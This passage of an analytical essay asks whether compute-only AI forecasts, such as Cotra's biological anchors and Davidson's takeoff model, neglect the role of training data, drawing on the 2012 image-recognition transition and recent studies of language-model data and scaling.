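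| AlexNet's design | About a fifth | 16.7 points | 0.9 points |
| AlexNet's design, smaller pictures | A sixth | 16.6 points | 1.0 points |
| ResNet-50 | A tenth | 20.2 points | 1.5 points |

The predictions assume that compute stays the same. Even if the ResNet-50 also had only a tenth of the compute, the formula would predict a loss of about six points.

The formula predicts the effect of compute more accurately. In the experiments with smaller pictures, a network lost 5.5 points when it had half as many filters per layer, which cut its arithmetic to roughly a quarter. The formula predicts a loss of 3.9. The same network lost 7.8 points when trained on a third of the images, more than it lost from the slightly larger cut in arithmetic. If those runs followed the same training schedule, images mattered more than compute for this network, which is the opposite of what the fitted coefficients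 imply.

The formula predicts 56.1% accuracy from one photograph per class, whereas Yosinski and colleagues got a few percent at most. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the formula far outside the range of their sample, so this comparison isn't a fair test, but it shows how flat the fitted data curve is.

### Why the data term is too small

The most likely reason is that the comparisons start with AlexNet and include only networks trained on at least the full 1.28 million images. The fit therefore uses the part of the learning curve where doubling the data adds little, and extends that slope to smaller datasets, where a doubling adds several points. It includes no hand-designed encodings and no networks trained on collections the size of Caltech-101, so it doesn't capture the change that took place in 2012.

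The fitted exponent, 0.063, is also far below the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured for the top-1 error of ResNets. Cutting the number of images to a tenth roughly doubles the error with their exponent, but raises the data term by only 16% with the fitted one.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their sample provides little evidence about the role of data. When they fitted the formula without further assumptions, the data coefficients took unrealistic values in about 5% of the resamples. For some versions of the formula, several very different sets of coefficients fitted almost equally well. To stabilize the estimates, they added prior distributions centered on zero, which pull a coefficient towards zero when the evidence for it is weak. These priors were fairly wide, so they may explain only a small part of the gap.

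These estimates can also be biased because researchers choose how much data to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines this problem in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which applied the same approach to text. Suppose that a lab with better methods can match its rivals with less data, and so doesn't collect more. Models trained on small datasets will then perform surprisingly well, and a formula that can't account for the quality of their methods will underestimate the effect of data.

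The fitted exponent for text was about 0.04, roughly a ninth of the 0.37 found in experiments that hold the method fixed. For images, the gap was fivefold. Whitfill calls his estimate of the resulting bias a first pass because the two kinds of study differ in other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their sample. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the labs with the most data have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year in the use of data is estimated at anything from 16.5% to 93%, depending on whether good methods are paired with large or small datasets.

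I would expect the same thing on ImageNet,

 where researchers without access to Google's photographs had more reason to improve their methods, but that is a guess.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

The formula counts images but doesn't measure their quality. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* also tested the effect of wrong labels, by randomly mislabeling 32% of the 1.2 million training images. Accuracy fell from 47.1% to 40.1%, about what the same network reached with 400,000 correctly labeled images (39.3%). An estimate based only on image counts would treat the mislabeled dataset as three times as large as the smaller clean one, and would attribute the effect of the wrong labels to some other factor.

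Separating the effect of better data from that of better methods hardly matters for networks trained only on ImageNet, because they all had the same photographs and labels. It matters much more for language models, whose developers keep changing the training text. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, but their formula can't separate gains due to better text from gains due to better use of the same text.

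Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that much of this "algorithmic progress" comes from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes his argument as the best case for that view. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a data labeling company, had revenue of over $1 billion. The earlier comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 also comes from Millidge.

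These are reasons to suspect a large data effect, but he offers little direct evidence of its size. High spending doesn't show how much the data helped, and Qwen3's training text differs from Llama 2's in amount as well as quality. Epoch AI accepts that data quality probably matters a great deal but doubts that it fully explains the measured progress, because some studies that try to exclude synthetic data still find very fast progress.

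Newer statistical work may not settle how much progress is due to data. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 language models that divides performance among compute, progress shared across the field and advantages specific to each company. Better training text could fall under either of the last two.

### Experiments that separate data from algorithms

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements from small language models and measuring the effect. At small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (an older network design) to transformers, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. But the advantage of transformers grew with compute, and extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets raised the estimated total to a factor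 of about 3,360.

The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, other improvements or errors in the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude for the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data themselves. They estimate its contribution from other studies at up to a factor of three and call that figure highly uncertain. Their total also includes a factor of 3.7 from training smaller models on more text, as Hoffmann's team recommended, so part of what they count as algorithmic progress comes from a decision about how much data to use.

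Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text saved as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one saved as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

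If these savings were independent, they would multiply to a factor of 44. The measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year for six years, or only about 15-fold in total. The credit due to data therefore depends on the order again, with better text contributing a factor of 12 if it comes first and about 4 if it comes second. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale gives data roughly 70% of the gain.

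This is the most direct support so far for Millidge's view, but only for small models. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well, and they note that many model improvements were meant to make larger training runs possible. The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, which contains many scientific papers, code and legal documents, did worse than models trained on an older and much smaller set of web pages, probably because the test questions were mostly about everyday English prose.

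Their result is hard to apply to 2012. In their experiment, a simple sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variance in test scores, so a better recipe tends to help whichever text is used. In image recognition, the better method depended on the dataset. The Fisher vector scored higher than the convolutional network on Caltech-256 but lower on ImageNet.

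## What compute-only forecasting models leave out

The best-known long-range forecasts of AI don't treat data as a separate input. They estimate how much training compute a capability requires, then when someone will be able to afford that much. Applied to image recognition in 2008, this method would have given about the right date for AlexNet, but it would have given the same date even if nobody had been building ImageNet.

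### A capability as an amount of compute

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She based her estimates on facts about biology, such as how much computation a human brain does. For most of her hypotheses, the requirement is a product:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

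$F$ is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the processing that corresponds to one second of human thought. $H$, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds the model has to run before it becomes clear whether a change has made it better or worse. $P$ is the number of weights, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points, each one horizon long. The constants $K$ and $\alpha$ describe how the need for data grows with model size. In one of Cotra's worked examples, $K$ is 1,700 and $\alpha$ is 0.8.

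Data enters the formula only as the number of data points, which grows with model size and is multiplied by the compute needed for each one. Cotra's central estimates for a model somewhat larger than a brain are $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second and $3 \times 10^{14}$ weights. With the constants above, such a model needs about 650 trillion data points. If each lasts a subjective year, training takes $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP, close to her median for long horizons. The forecast includes the compute needed to process this data, but not the cost or time needed to obtain it.

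| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | How data enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain computation, about 32 seconds per data point | $10^{31}$ | Grows with the number of weights |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain computation, about 9 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | Grows with the number of weights |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain computation, about 1 year | $10^{38}$ | Grows with the number of weights |
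| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | Grows with the number of weights |
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to adulthood | $10^{28}$ | Not counted separately |
| Evolution | Computation over the whole of evolution since early neurons | $10^{41}$ | Not counted separately |

In the fourth part of her report, Cotra says that her probabilities should be somewhat lower because datasets and environments (the real or simulated settings in which a model practices) might not be ready when the compute is. According to Epoch AI, she also left 10% for the possibility that all the anchors greatly underestimate the compute needed, but that is a general margin for error that doesn't depend on which data a task needs. According to the blog Cold Takes, the underlying assumption is that transformative AI would probably follow once someone could pay for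 the compute. The blog warns that giving an AI enough attempts at the key task could be prohibitively difficult.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. The inputs combine into one quantity:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\$} \times \$\ \text{spent}$$

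"Software" measures how efficiently algorithms use each FLOP. In Tom Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks at $10^{32}$ effective FLOP and all of them at $10^{36}$. His simulations, which also include AI speeding up research on chips and algorithms, give a median of about three years between the two milestones.

Davidson's framework doesn't include data as a factor, which he lists among its limitations. He suggests that a fuller model might define a "FLOP-data gap" that developers could cross with more compute or better data. He also notes that, unlike some of his other inputs, the supply of high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years. He estimates that the transition would take about 30% longer than the simulations suggest, partly to allow for work such as gathering data.

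### How a scaling law hides the need for data

The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models does have a data term. With $N$ for the number of weights and $D$ for the number of training tokens, the loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

If the model processes each token once, training takes about $C = 6ND$ FLOP. For a fixed $C$, the loss is lowest when a small percentage increase in $N$ or in $D$ would help equally, which means $aA/N^{a} = bB/D^{b}$. Solving for $N$ and $D$ and putting them back into the law gives

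$$L = E + \frac{G}{C^{ab/(a+b)}}$$

where $G$ is another constant. $D$ has disappeared, so the loss now seems to depend on compute alone. But the curve holds only if developers can always get the best amount of data for each level of compute. As Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, point out, many earlier studies implicitly assumed an unlimited supply of fresh text.

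Hoffmann's team recommended about 20 tokens per weight, which makes $C = 0.3D^2$. A hundred times as much compute therefore calls for ten times as much text. If only $S$ tokens exist, the compute-only curve is valid up to $0.3S^2$ FLOP. Beyond that, a model trained once on each token can't get below a loss of $E + B/S^{b}$, however large it is.

### A forecast made in 2008

Suppose that someone in 2008 had used Cotra's formula to forecast when a program would name everyday photographs in 1,000 classes as accurately as AlexNet later did. To make the test generous, give the forecaster AlexNet's size and Cotra's constants from 2020. Each data point is a single image. A network with 60 million weights then needs

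$$1{,}700 \times (6 \times 10^{7})^{0.8} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{9}$$

images. At 1.45 billion FLOP per image, the total is about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, roughly nine times what AlexNet's training run took. That is a small error for this kind of forecast.

The forecaster would then have looked up the price of compute. If a dollar bought a quarter as much computing power in 2008 as in 2012, twenty graphics cards costing perhaps $10,000 in total could have finished the run in under three weeks. This estimate ignores limits on memory and on splitting the work between cards. The forecaster would have concluded that the capability was already affordable in 2008.

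The calculation doesn't consider whether the images existed. The 2.8 billion figure is the number of images processed, including repeats, not the number of different images. The largest clean general collection in 2008, Caltech-256, had about 30,000 photographs, so the run would have needed over 90,000 passes, compared with AlexNet's 90. Zeiler and Fergus's network, trained from scratch on Caltech-256, was much less accurate than the Fisher vector.

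TinyImages already had almost 80 million photographs, but without reliable labels, so adding a count of available photographs to a compute-only forecast wouldn't have fixed it. A useful data estimate would have had to specify what kind of data was needed, how much of it existed and how long the rest would take to make.

A compute-only forecast would still have gotten the date of the image recognition transition about right. Cotra defines a compute requirement as the amount researchers could use successfully after two to five years of trying. Starting from 2008, that gives 2010 to 2013, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The forecast would have worked because Li had started building the ImageNet dataset in 2007, but the dataset wasn't one of its inputs. If her lab had run out of money, the formula would have given the same dates.

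Missing labels also explain only part of the delay between 2008 and 2012, because the contest's training images were available from 2010. After that, the transition still required methods such as dropout and someone to combine them, which a compute-based model can treat as algorithmic progress.

### How serious the omission is

The argument that compute-only forecasts make a serious mistake has four premises:

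- Some capabilities need a kind of data that doesn't yet exist in sufficient quantity.
- Without that data, more compute adds little.
- Creating the data takes money and time, and cheaper chips don't shorten the wait.
- The wait is long enough to change the forecast.

The image case strongly supports the idea that useful data can be missing. For language models, the data happened to exist already, because people had written trillions of words for other reasons. An unsolved dataset can be hard because it has too few examples to learn from. Nobody had solved Caltech-256 or PASCAL VOC when ImageNet appeared, and a bigger dataset still made a large difference. This counts against a reply made in the discussion of the forum post *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, that researchers aren't short of datasets because there are usually plenty that AI hasn't yet solved.

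Compute added little to networks trained on small photo collections. The usual reply is that compute can make data through self-supervision, synthetic examples or simulated tasks. Cotra's plan for long horizons relies on generating data this way. Copies of a model would compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, much as game-playing systems train against themselves.

How well a compute-only forecast works depends on the task. Cotra estimates that training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person would take about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and cost $200 million. Her formula implies about 65 billion hours of play, which a games console can generate cheaply. If the skill required practice with people instead, the compute requirement would be the same, but at an assumed $10 an hour the practice would cost $650 billion, over 3,000 times as much as the compute.

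SimCLR showed that extra compute can replace most of the labels used to train an image recognition model, though not the photographs. It appeared eight years after AlexNet, so a forecaster who expects compute to replace labels also has to estimate when someone will find a method for doing it.

Another common reply is that data is cheap beside compute at large scale. A developer that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years with a tenth of that sum. AlexNet's labels probably cost far more than its graphics cards, but by 2025 the balance had reversed. The DINOv3 project used about 9 million hours of chip time, which at an assumed $2 an hour would cost $18 million, hundreds of times the estimated price of labeling the contest images. This reply gets stronger as training runs grow, as long as data doesn't get more expensive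 at the same rate, but the 2,000 professionals would still need five years to do the work.

People also argue that developers will put money and effort into data once it is the obvious bottleneck. That is a good description of image recognition after 2012, when Google and Facebook assembled their much larger collections. But in 2008 few people knew what data to ask for, so demand could do little to increase the supply.

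Delays of a few years matter little in a forecast that spans decades. ImageNet took two to three years to build, while Cotra's model had a median date in the early 2050s. An error of that size would have been negligible compared with her uncertainty about compute, which covered more than ten orders of magnitude. The image case supports the defenders of compute-only models on this point, but their defense has weakened as forecasts have become shorter. Adding a three-year wait for data to Davidson's three-year transition would double its length.

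### How much text is left

Data has since become a visible limit for language models too. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the stock of public text written by people. Its current figures date from 2024.

| Source | Tokens (trillions) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages indexed by search engines | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
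| Whole web, including pages that search engines don't index | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. But training on the same text several times can help as much as having three to five times more of it. Together, these adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens for the indexed web.

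The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the full stock of 400 trillion tokens in about four years, so the median date for using it up is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, 400 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP.

This is far below the amounts in the forecasts. A text model trained by the same rule with Davidson's $10^{36}$ FLOP would need $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ tokens, about 4,500 times the effective stock. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because his figure assumes 2020 algorithms and allows for tasks with long horizons, where each data point takes more compute. Still, forecasters need to explain where the data for such a run would come from, which they can overlook if they estimate only the compute required.

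Pictures and video could add to the supply of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. They mention synthetic data and more efficient learning as ways for progress to continue after the text runs out.

### Training with fixed data and abundant compute

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per weight, the supply of text would have to double every year to keep up. They therefore tested how good a model can get with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute.

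One language-model study used only 200 million tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, so that training models far too large for the data would be practical. With the usual settings, the models overfitted. Too many passes over the text made them worse, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Large image networks trained on small photo collections overfitted in much the same way.

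The main remedy was a much stronger penalty on large weights, up to about 30 times the usual strength. Larger models then did better again, and the loss followed

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions of weights. At 1.4 billion weights, the first term is less than 0.04, so making the model larger still could hardly help. The floor of 3.43 depends on the amount of text and the method, and compute can't remove it.

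Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the floor to 3.27. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated limit of combining this averaging with larger models. In a separate test on mathematical web pages, averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) continues this work on regularization and scaling laws.

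Compute can therefore replace a lot of text, as it replaced labels in image recognition, but only with methods designed to make that trade. If the fivefold saving also held for the largest models, it would postpone a shortage by about two years at the rate training sets have been growing. Kim and colleagues' curves suggest that the saving continues with more text, but extending them to 10 trillion tokens is a very long extrapolation.

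### Data in current forecasts

The record so far suggests that compute-only forecasts were too slow, which is the opposite of the error that leaving out data would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with later measurements. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. When the forecaster John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2030.

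Data may still account for part of that error. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study, in which every network trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so better data couldn't have contributed to the result. Better data can improve language models, and the usual measures count that gain as algorithmic progress, as Millidge has argued. Astral Codex Ten gives a different explanation, that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target and algorithms improve faster on hard ones. Both explanations could be true, but the corrected version of Davidson's model still has only compute and algorithms as inputs, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

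The distinction between data and compute matters because data may not keep improving at the same pace. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) acknowledges that many forecasts, including its author's own, extrapolate a trend that may come largely from better data. So far, developers have improved their data by filtering out poor text and paying experts for good examples. Once AI outperforms those experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, which is harder.

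Forethought distinguishes between the quantity of data, its quality and its coverage, meaning whether it includes the necessary skills at all. Limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. The gap in coverage is more like the one in image recognition before ImageNet. For instance, there is plenty of code to learn from but little data showing how a good researcher decides what to try next. If skills learned on one task don't carry over well to others, developers may have to create data for most parts of AI research before AI can do that research.

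Its author nevertheless expects data to slow rapid AI progress rather than stop it, and would be surprised if it more than doubled the time needed. This adjustment to the forecast is argued rather than modeled. The main argument is that AI systems doing AI research could find learning methods that need as little data as people do. To teach a job to a system that learns this way, 1,000 people could record their work for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience. The author is less sure that companies would agree to share the recordings.
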